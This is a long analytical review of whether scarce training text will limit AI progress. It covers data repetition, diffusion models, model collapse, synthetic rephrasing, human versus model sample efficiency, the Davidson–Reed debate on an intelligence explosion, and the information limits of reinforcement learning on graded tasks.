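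Even if the gains hold, they postpone the date when text runs out by a limited amount. If computation grows fivefold a year, doubling the value of each token delays that date by about ten months, and a fivefold gain delays it by two years. A twofold gain seems plausible for large models, since it requires changing only one setting. A fivefold gain would need a large-scale demonstration, and nobody has published one.

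### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model always predicts text from left to right, while a diffusion language model learns by filling in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage. Each pass hides different tokens, so the diffusion model has new predictions to make when it sees the same text again. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, applied Muennighoff's formula to both kinds of model and found that diffusion models gained more from repeated text.

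The advantage appears only after many passes. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that with a single pass, diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary models for the same computation. But extrapolating from more than 21,000 training runs, they predict that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its error began to rise. By the usual rule, such a run would take about 7 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of what Grok 4 used. The paper is a draft and the prediction is still untested, but a large developer could afford to test it.

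Xu and colleagues give good reason to doubt that diffusion itself causes the advantage. They trained models of 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With standard weight decay, the diffusion model's error was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88, in line with the earlier studies. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's error was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. These last two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true error, but the large gap disappeared. The earlier studies had mostly compared diffusion models with ordinary models that were overfitting.

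Diffusion may still be useful for training on scarce text. But a forecaster should not add its gains to those from weight decay, because both methods work largely by preventing the same problem.

### How model collapse happens

Model collapse is the loss of quality that occurs when each generation of models trains on text generated by the previous generation. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The process begins with sampling error. Suppose one article in a million describes a rare disease, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. If the model writes a million articles, there is a 37% chance that none of them describes the disease.

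The next model trains only on those articles. If the disease is missing from them, the model's own articles will almost certainly leave it out too. If the disease happens to appear twice, the model learns a frequency twice the true one. Frequencies drift at random in this way, but once a topic's frequency reaches zero, nothing brings it back. Over many generations, rare topics disappear and the text becomes more uniform.

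Besides sampling error, generated text contains errors that arise because a model can't represent every pattern in its training text and because training doesn't find the best possible parameters. The next generation of models, trained on this text, learns these errors as if they were facts about the world and adds its own.

Shumailov and colleagues showed this with a language model of 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation, and later models increasingly produced text that the original model would almost never have produced. The decline was much smaller when the team kept a tenth of the original articles in every round.

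### Adding generated text instead of replacing human text

Developers have little reason to throw away their human text, so they are unlikely to replace all of it with generated text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested a more realistic case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), training each new model on the original data plus everything earlier models had generated.

The result can be calculated exactly for linear regression, a simple statistical model that fits a line to data. If each model's output replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, and the errors add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. The tenth model then has 1.55 times the error of the first, and no later model exceeds about 1.64 times. Small language models trained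 on children's stories behaved similarly. Their quality fell when the data was replaced and held steady when it accumulated.

This answers the strongest claims about collapse, but it doesn't show that generated text is useful. In the regression example, the later models are still worse than the first. The accumulating dataset also grows every round, so later models get more training. Kim and colleagues point out that these comparisons did not match the amount of data or computation.

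Their own work provides better evidence that a model can benefit from its own output. They trained a 300-million-parameter model, generated text from it without a prompt, and trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original human text. The new model clearly outperformed the first. One theory is that the second model combines what the first one learned with what it learns by itself, much like a small ensemble. The human text was essential. They ran this for only one generation, so we don't know whether the gain would continue.

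### What self-training can add without an outside signal

The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, limits what a model can learn from its own output. Facts about the world influence what people write, human text shapes the model, and the model produces synthetic text. Each step can lose information about the world but can't add any, because nothing new from the world is involved. For example, a model trained on histories of Rome can write more of them, but it can't discover the contents of a lost letter.

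A model can still improve within this limit on information, because it may fail to use much of what it already has. Generated text can state the same fact in several ways, connect facts from different documents, or write out steps of an argument that a textbook skipped. A mathematical proof adds no information beyond the axioms in this sense, yet finding one can take centuries. Self-training can therefore use computation to get more out of existing knowledge. It helps most in fields where the answer follows from what is already written down, and it can't replace experiments.

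In practice, a model that chooses its own training text must also rate the text's quality. If it rates its most typical output highest, training will make its output more typical still, and rare but correct answers will disappear much as they do in model collapse. An outside check, such as whether a program compiles or a proof is valid, breaks this loop because the result doesn't depend on the model's ratings. Each check therefore adds information, though a simple pass or fail adds at most one bit.

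*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-training works where answers can be checked and degrades where they can't. It reports that almost all recent systems for revising a model's answers rely on an external signal, after earlier work showed that models asked to correct their own reasoning often made it worse. In one study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, revision improved style and fluency more than accuracy, and made the translations read more like the revising model's usual writing.

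The survey is more a guide to the field than a measurement of it. It relied on simple rules and a single annotator to sort the papers, most of which appeared in 2026 and have had little scrutiny. However, its main finding agrees with the theory.

### Rephrased text in pretraining

Rephrasing is the most common way to generate pretraining text from human sources. A developer gives a model a real document and asks it for a clearer version, a summary, or questions and answers. The facts come from the document, so the model is less likely to invent them or leave out rare subjects.

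Moonshot compared rephrasing with plain repetition while developing Kimi K2 (2025). A model trained for ten passes over the same text answered 23.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A model trained for one pass over ten rephrased versions scored 28.9%. Changing the wording evidently helped the model learn the facts and not just the sentences. Moonshot was still cautious with its larger collections, rephrasing each at most twice.

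*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) reports the broadest published comparison, covering more than 1,000 models trained on different mixtures. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds human text reached the same error five to ten times faster when the training budget was large. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Textbook-style text that a model wrote without a source document did considerably worse when used alone, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

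DatologyAI, which sells data preparation, reports similar gains in *BeyondWeb* (2025). Models trained up to 7.7 times faster on its rephrased data than on open web text, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on that data beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on an older synthetic collection. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but Kang's independent experiments make it believable.

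This kind of speed-up saves computation, but a forecaster could easily mistake it for an increase in the supply of text. If 30% of the best mixture is synthetic, 100 trillion human tokens support a mixture of only 143 trillion, which postpones the date when text runs out by about five months. The best synthetic share could be higher for a developer short of human text, who would otherwise have to repeat it, but Kang's result doesn't establish this. According to Xu and colleagues, Kim's group found in 2026 that error keeps falling as researchers generate more rephrased versions of the same documents. This suggests that the supply can stretch further than the 30% figure implies, at least for small training sets.

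All these results are harder to interpret because the rewriting model has usually trained on trillions of tokens, so its text may contain knowledge that isn't in the document it is rewriting. This helps a company that is catching up with the leaders. A company that already has the strongest model has no better model to draw on, so it should expect a smaller gain.

### Discounting a claimed token count

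These findings allow a rough correction when a company announces the size of its training set:

1. **Unique tokens.** Separate human text from generated text and count each human token once. Only this figure can be compared with the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens on the public web.
2. **Passes.** Convert repeated human text into fresh text with Muennighoff's formula. Use R* values of 7.75 and 38.7 for a low and a high estimate. If the model is very large for its unique data, even the low estimate may be too generous.
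3. **Source of synthetic text.** For rephrased documents, use extra passes over the originals as the low estimate and fresh text as the high one. If a stronger model wrote the text from memory, treat it as knowledge borrowed from that model.
4. **Checking.** Give unchecked text with no source document a value of zero in a cautious estimate. Text that has passed a reliable check may be worth more than its length suggests, depending on the verifier and the task.

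Suppose a company says it trained a model on 100 trillion tokens. Of these, 80 trillion come from 16 passes over 5 trillion tokens of human text. Another 12 trillion are rephrased versions of the same documents, and the remaining 8 trillion are unchecked text that a model wrote without a source document.

The 16 passes are worth 38 to 67 trillion fresh tokens. At the low end, the rephrased text is equivalent to 2.4 more passes and adds less than 2 trillion tokens. At the high end, it adds 12 trillion. The unchecked text adds nothing. The claimed 100 trillion tokens are therefore worth between 40 and 79 trillion fresh ones, and all of it comes from 5 trillion tokens that people wrote.

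## Judging whether better learning can replace more data

The fast scenario depends on finding a learning method that needs about as little data as a person does. Critics of this scenario argue that no method can learn from data that nobody has recorded.

### Calculating the gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel compares how much language people and models learn from. He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to 210 million words, or about 280 million tokens, which Patel rounds to 200 million. Qwen3's training set of 36 trillion tokens is about 130,000 times the 280 million estimate. Patel puts the gap at close to a million times, but that would require a training set of about 200 trillion tokens, far more than any developer has disclosed.

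Language is only a small part of what a child takes in. Patel thinks the other senses would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, Qwen3's training text would be only 360 times as large as the child's input. Measured in bits, the child takes in more than Qwen3. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, which adds up to 3,800 trillion bits by age 18. Qwen3's text holds 144 trillion, at roughly 4 bits per token.

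Most of those bits are redundant, because what we see usually changes little from one second to the next. Patel also points out that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, so sensory data probably doesn't explain much of the human advantage.

Evolution is harder to dismiss, because even a short genome could specify how to learn and what to pay attention to. Patel concludes that evolution can't have given us anything like a trained model, since the human genome's roughly 3 billion letters would fit in 750 megabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. But a smaller head start can still help a lot. In a 2018 study by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed more than twenty when its objects were disguised so that ladders and monsters no longer looked like themselves.

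The comparison also depends on what counts as the same skill. A 16-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent about 93,000 waking hours in the physical world. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which at 30 miles an hour is 6.7 million hours, or about 70 times the teenager's waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, or about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours at the same speed. Patel claims that the gap is at least a thousandfold even with childhood included, which fits Tesla but not Waymo, unless Waymo's simulated miles count too. Both companies also need a driving system that is safer than a teenager and can run on a car's computer.

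Qwen3's training tokens likewise cover law, chemistry and more than a hundred languages, and nobody learns all of that from 280 million tokens. So the gap for any one skill is smaller than a factor of 130,000, though nobody has measured how much smaller.

### Why bigger models would not close it

Larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while a leading model has perhaps 5 trillion parameters. Patel therefore asks how much less data a model would need if its size were unlimited.

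The scaling law gives an answer. When a developer has balanced size and data in the best way, the error from limited size is b/a times the error from limited data. An infinitely large model has no size error, so its data error can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before it does any worse. The amount of text it needs therefore falls by a factor of:

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

This is 8.5 with Hoffmann's constants and about 7 with Besiroglu's refitted ones. Patel rounds it to 10. If the gap is in the thousands, people must either learn differently from current models or start with a lot of useful structure.

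### Davidson's case for an efficient learner

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson imagines a software intelligence explosion, in which automated researchers rapidly improve AI while the supply of computation stays roughly constant. He expects this to compress many years of research into one and to produce AI that learns at least as efficiently as a person.

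Davidson sees several ways to reach human-level sample efficiency. Researchers could improve training from scratch, although he is unsure this would be enough, because it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of such training has improved so far. They could extend in-context learning, in which a model learns from its input without changing its parameters. They could also generate practice data from a few real examples, or look for a new paradigm.

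The human example shows that such a method exists, but not how much computation it would need on AI chips. Many known ways to learn more from each example use extra computation, which is scarce in Davidson's scenario. For example, EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After two hours of play per game, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. On Private Eye, which requires long exploration, it scored 100 points, compared with a human benchmark of about 70,000.

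Davidson then argues that the learning method would carry over between fields. AlphaZero's learning method masters both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also works for images, sound and robot control. Davidson proposes that researchers develop a learning method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or government IT systems. A method that passed these tests would probably work on physical jobs too.

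These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it needs little data there. AlphaZero could play itself millions of times because board games have exact rules and a clear winner. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied the Transformer to images in 2020, it did worse than older networks on medium-sized datasets and overtook them only on much larger ones. Human learning is better evidence for Davidson's view, since the same brain can learn physics or medicine from a modest amount of data in that field.

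Another problem is that the automated researchers would have to do excellent research before they had found the efficient learner. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that good research judgement in a fast-moving field requires learning from few examples. If so, the explosion might not start until AI already learned about as efficiently as people do.

Davidson accepts part of this. Current models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts and programs about it, and nothing comparable would exist for a technique an AI had just invented. He calls the resulting slowdown a "paradigm tax". He expects a further slowdown once models surpass the experts whose work they learn from, because they would then have to construct better examples themselves. In the meantime, people could handle the parts of research that have little data. He would be surprised if these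 problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, but he gives no calculation to support this judgement.

He also proposes a way to collect data for ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would capture more than 300 years of experience. A learner as efficient as a person would get the equivalent of about eight full careers from that data. A learner that needs a thousand times as much experience would get the equivalent of four months on the job, which is too little for most professions. The proposal therefore works only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

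### Reed's reply that the data does not exist

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even a far more efficient learner learns nothing from zero examples. He thinks most occupations have no examples to learn from because text on the web describes the work without recording the steps. For example, Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

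Programming is the main exception, because the code that people publish is the work itself. Reed asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and guesses that replacing the missing material would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks AI developers face a similar task in most other fields.

Written descriptions give at least some help in learning most jobs. A medical student who has read the textbook learns faster on the ward than one who hasn't. Apprentices also learn unrecorded skills by watching someone and then trying the work themselves, and an efficient AI could do the same. Once an employer gave the AI that access, better learning would help it acquire tacit knowledge with much less watching and practice.

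Studies that nobody has run are a harder case, because watching a pharmacologist work won't reveal the effects of an untested drug. A better learner might need fewer trials, but it would still have to wait for the results. Reed adds that some information, such as whether customers will buy a new product, doesn't exist until people make choices. He doubts that even a very intelligent simulator could supply it. The lack of such information matters a lot for running a company but much less for preparing its accounts.

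Reed also doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. Davidson says evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet the same ability turned out to work for string theory. Reed says evolution succeeded because it had diverse problems to select on. The example can't settle the matter, because life on the savanna, with its tools, weather, illness and other people, was far more varied than any current set of training tasks.

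Davidson and Reed disagree less than their titles suggest. Davidson accepts that missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research and that AI would need real-world data to learn most jobs. But he expects competitive industries to automate most work within a year of the intelligence explosion, while Reed expects the data to arrive only through slow and expensive deployment across the economy. Davidson's estimate also depends on companies sharing their records, which many currently refuse to do. He expects exclusive contracts and competition to change their minds.

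### Patel's case for expert demonstrations in every field

Patel bases his view on what developers buy today. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one, so developers first pay experts to show it how. The companies that supply this work advertise for lawyers to write realistic merger documents and for specialists to turn old files into polished Word documents. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

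This is good evidence about current methods but weaker evidence about future ones, since developers would buy demonstrations today even if they expected a better method next year. The industry's revenue also overstates the amount of expert work. Mercor, one of the suppliers, reportedly takes in about $2 billion a year, but Forethought notes such figures include suppliers' margins, less skilled work and sales to other customers.

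Patel also cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that data must be driving progress, because rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its training tricks that way. But training tricks also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs, so the short lag is only weak evidence for his claim.

He concedes that AI may be profitable even if it learns inefficiently. A developer pays once to teach a model a common task, then spreads the cost over billions of uses. AI could therefore automate much office work while still needing vast amounts of data for each new skill, so forecasts shouldn't treat revenue growth as evidence that AI learns efficiently.

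### How fast learning methods have improved

Davidson's timetable depends partly on past progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of about 2.8 a year, or roughly 22,000 over the decade they studied. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores and gives a higher rate, about sixfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

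These estimates measure savings in computation. If the savings applied equally to data, closing the gap would take ln(gap)/ln(annual gain) years. The last column of the table assumes instead that a threefold saving in computation comes from shrinking both the model and its training text by a factor of 1.7.

| A person's data by age 18 | Gap with Qwen3 | Years at 3 times a year, all saving data | Years at 6 times a year, all saving data | Years at 3 times a year, split between size and data |
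|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million tokens (language only) | 130,000 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 21 |
| 10 billion tokens | 3,600 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 100 billion tokens | 360 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 11 |

An explosion that produced ten years of progress in one year would nearly close even the largest gap if all of that progress reduced the amount of data needed. If the savings were split between model size and data, the explosion would fall just short of closing even the smallest gap. Davidson's argument is therefore reasonable if past progress reduced the amount of data needed and could continue without more computation.

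### Whether the progress saved data

There is some evidence that better learning can replace more data. Ho and colleagues concluded that most progress was what Cunningham and colleagues call "data-augmenting", meaning that it worked as if each token counted for more. But this kind of statistical fit can't show whether the model learned better from the same text or the developer gave it better text.

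Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks better text explains much of the measured gain. According to Reed, so does Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate. Davidson finds it quite plausible that a large part of the gain came from data quality, and says forecasts like his own may therefore have been too aggressive. Filtering and expert demonstrations raise the quality of training data toward the best human work, but they do little to show how a model could learn a new field from a handful of examples.

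In 2024, Li and colleagues compared pretraining datasets and claimed that their new one was about ten times as efficient, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold gain is 23% of a 22,000-fold improvement, so better web text explains a sizeable minority of the progress up to 2023. The share could be higher since then, because developers have bought so much expert data, and estimates based on benchmarks count any gain in scores from better data as a gain from better algorithms.

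Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the gains came from by removing modern improvements from a small Transformer, first one at a time and then in combination. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer from the older LSTM network design, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. They then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved, and the researchers estimate that it would reach 352-fold in a large 2023 training run.

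By their calculation, two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain, again on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the Transformer and the move to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, which saved computation by training smaller models on more text. At least one important advance therefore increased the demand for data.

Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the fitted trend would greatly change the figure of 352. Their total is also smaller than Ho's by a factor of 6.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can't resolve the disagreement, because it assumes that gains don't depend on scale, without the data to test that assumption.

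If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress would slow when computation stops growing, as it roughly does in Davidson's scenario. Davidson agrees that this could very plausibly block the explosion, but he classes it as a shortage of computation rather than data. The distinction matters little for judging a one-year forecast, because the efficient learner would arrive late either way. How much the shortage would weaken the improvement loop is a separate calculation.

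### Training on a child's share of words

Researchers can also test sample efficiency directly by limiting a model to the amount of language a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge has done this since 2023, partly to encourage methods that need less data, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Its two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words. Children hear a few million words a year, so the smaller limit is roughly what a child hears in the first few years of life, and the larger is what a child hears by the early teens.

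Entrants may make ten passes over the text and use unlimited computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). The best 2025 entry for language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words and changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined this with ordinary next-word prediction.

Scores in the small track remain low. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries from September 2026. They chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On everyday physical reasoning they scored 36% to 41%, compared with 37.5% for guessing. They did worst at tracking moving objects, scoring 17% to 29%. Most young children can do this when they watch someone move a key from a drawer to a box.

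The comparison is somewhat unfair because a child has handled keys and boxes, while these models have only read about them. The entrants also have far less money than a leading AI company. Still, the contest has run for four years with no limit on computation, and nobody has come close to matching a child's understanding by training a model on only as many words of text as a child encounters.

The 2026 results include a small test of Davidson's claim that automated researchers would find better methods. The two highest-scoring models in the list came from Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University. Yang and colleagues report that it chose the questions, ran the experiments and used what it learned to improve its own first model. Its score rose by 0.23 points, from 42.02 to 42.25, while the best outside entry scored 41.80. The result is self-reported and shows no sudden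 leap in efficiency, though a far larger team of stronger AI researchers might do much better.

### Observations that would favour each side

Rising spending on expert data fits both views, because Davidson also expects it to continue until the efficient learner arrives. A more informative measure would be how many demonstrations a model needs to reach a fixed standard in a field it has not trained on. If that number fell about tenfold with each generation of models, Patel's account would soon be out of date. If it stayed flat while benchmark scores rose, developers would still have to buy expert data for each field they wanted to improve in. Developers could measure this now, but none of them publishes it.

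A BabyLM entry could provide public evidence for Davidson's view. If a model trained from scratch on 100 million words reasoned about as well as one trained on trillions, that would show that software can learn this efficiently. The result would be weaker evidence if a stronger model had written or selected the training text.

Reed's claim needs to be tested outside the data centre. Developers could take a method they had perfected on digital tasks and let the AI watch a few experts for several weeks in a trade with almost no written record. If the AI was competent by the end, that would show that missing records delay AI by only weeks. If it needed thousands of recordings, or several redesigns before it learned anything useful, forecasters would have to allow the same amount of time for every similar trade.

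## Measuring what automatically graded tasks can teach

Training a model on tasks that a program can grade takes very little human text, because the model writes its own attempts and the program can grade them continuously. This makes such tasks the obvious way around a shortage of data. How much they help depends on how much the model learns from each grade and whether the skill carries over to work that no program can grade.

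### How a model learns from a grade

Suppose a developer gives a model an algebra problem with a known answer. The model writes 16 solutions, and a verifier scores each one 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average score is 0.25. The training program subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for a right solution and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the right solutions slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely. Researchers call this method GRPO, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of it.

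The developer never has to show the model how to solve the problem. However, each solution gets a single score, which doesn't identify the step that earned it. If all 16 solutions fail, every score equals the average and the parameters don't change, as *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out. The same happens if all 16 succeed.

### AlphaZero, where the rules supply unlimited data

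DeepMind's AlphaZero shows what this kind of training can do under ideal conditions. It began by playing random chess moves against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations. After each game, the training program adjusted AlphaZero's network to predict the moves the search had favoured and who had won. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

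DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. The full training run lasted nine hours and covered 44 million games. Two people playing nonstop, at an hour per game, would need about 5,000 years to play that many. Training this fast required thousands of specialised chips, but it also depended on the rules of chess, which let a computer simulate every game exactly and determine the result without error. AlphaZero also played against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was, which kept the difficulty right.

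Few other tasks offer all of this. A language model also can't start from random play, because it would almost never write a correct proof by chance and so would almost never earn a reward. It has to start from pretraining on human text.

### DeepSeek-R1, the language-model case

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known test in January 2025. It produced R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without first training the model on worked solutions. The rewards depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added some worked examples and further training, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

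R1-Zero's training on automatically graded tasks took about 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of the computation used in pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. But its solutions grew from several hundred tokens to around 9,000 during training, so part of the improvement came from learning to calculate for longer. The developer must pay for that extra computation each time someone uses the model.

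### How little one grade says

A pass-or-fail grade carries the most information when the result is hardest to predict. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information per grade, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, a pass-or-fail grade carries an average of 1 bit of information. At 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits, but 99 grades in 100 are failures that carry about 0.014 bits each, so the average is only 0.08 bits. These amounts don't depend on the length of the attempt. The table also shows how often a group of attempts contains any success to learn from.

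| Success rate | Most information per grade | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Chance of a success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 1.6% | 6.2% |

Developers choose tasks according to how often the model succeeds at them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, and several wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

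Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, built a wider argument on this calculation in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that a model gains about 3 bits from each token through most of pretraining. In RL, a model may have to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or a million on a long software task, to earn one grade worth at most 1 bit. That is at most 0.0001 or 0.000001 bits per token, so pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token. The gap widens as tasks get longer, which matters for anyone who expects AI to learn month-long projects by trial and error.

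Dwarkesh Patel adds that a model spends most of its training at low success rates. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same computation, going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much as going from 1 in 10 to near certainty. On that assumption, RL gives a useful amount of information only late in training, when the model is already fairly good. The assumption is doubtful because scaling laws describe how a model's error falls, not how its success rate rises from near zero.

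Both writers accept that a bit of information from RL may be worth far more than a bit from pretraining. The RL bit shows whether the model's method worked, while the pretraining bit may only record the exact wording of a careless forum comment. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem. The resulting 1.6 million grades could hold at most 205 kilobytes of information, about as much as one small photograph. Assuming 3 bits per token, the model's pretraining data contained roughly 66 million times as much. Yet the short RL run consistently improved the model's mathematics.

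Developers can also give more informative grades. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that the original model never solved, so ordinary RL had nothing to reward. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the tasks completely, but that was enough for pass-or-fail training to work, and the model eventually solved nearly all of them. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) reports that most of the gain in its experiments came from grading the steps rather than the outcome. Grading this way requires someone to know what a good partial solution looks like, which is easy for a program with 20 tests and much harder for a business plan.

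### How returns fall as computation grows

Khatri and colleagues measured what happens when a developer keeps spending on RL. They fitted this curve to a model's success rate on mathematics problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computation spent on RL, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the success rate would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

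Suppose a model starts at 20%, B is 1, and the ceiling is 61%, the value Khatri and colleagues estimated for their best method. The model reaches 40.5% at C_mid, 57.3% with ten times as much computation, and 60.6% with a hundred times as much, so the second tenfold increase adds only about three percentage points.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, while most other popular adjustments only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that a larger model overtook the one in the main experiments with a sixth of the RL computation. A plateau in one training run is therefore weak evidence that RL has reached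 its limit. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve can't predict performance on other kinds of work.

In later studies, RL was also predictable within a narrow field. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), small experiments in two simulated games predicted the results of training runs up to 100 times larger. Cheng and colleagues had mixed results with language models. The accuracy of the predictions varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

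### Whether cheap RL gains are over

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord reads OpenAI's published charts as showing that 100 times more computation at the time of use raises a model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same improvement from RL training would take 10,000 times more training computation. He combines this with estimates that a 100-fold increase in pretraining computation, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase at the time of use. Matching that step through RL alone would then take a millionfold increase in RL training computation.

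RL was still worthwhile at first because it used so little computation. If RL takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In July 2025, xAI indicated that Grok 4 had reached this point, and Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from RL increases that add little to total computation.

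Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis of its first charts, and the slopes are based on a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. The best recipe from Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on comparable tests. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using AI at a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, which makes long reasoning less of a lasting expense.

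The low information per grade doesn't explain Ord's slope either. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining at every stage, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The slope falls only if RL gets less efficient as training goes on, as it would if attempts got longer. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times more computation allows only ten times as many steps.

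Progress has not slowed since Ord wrote, though his argument might suggest it would. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Nobody outside the company can say how much of this came from RL, so the finding doesn't refute his estimate of how much compute RL needs, but it does show that forecasters can't infer a general slowdown from that estimate.

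RL also depends on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could control all of the data. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then trained them on puzzles with RL. Models that had learned more in pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL and gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. The best share of computation for RL grew with total computation, from 5% to 32% for one small model. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same dependence on pretraining. If this holds at full scale, a developer that runs short of pretraining text will also gain less from its graded tasks.

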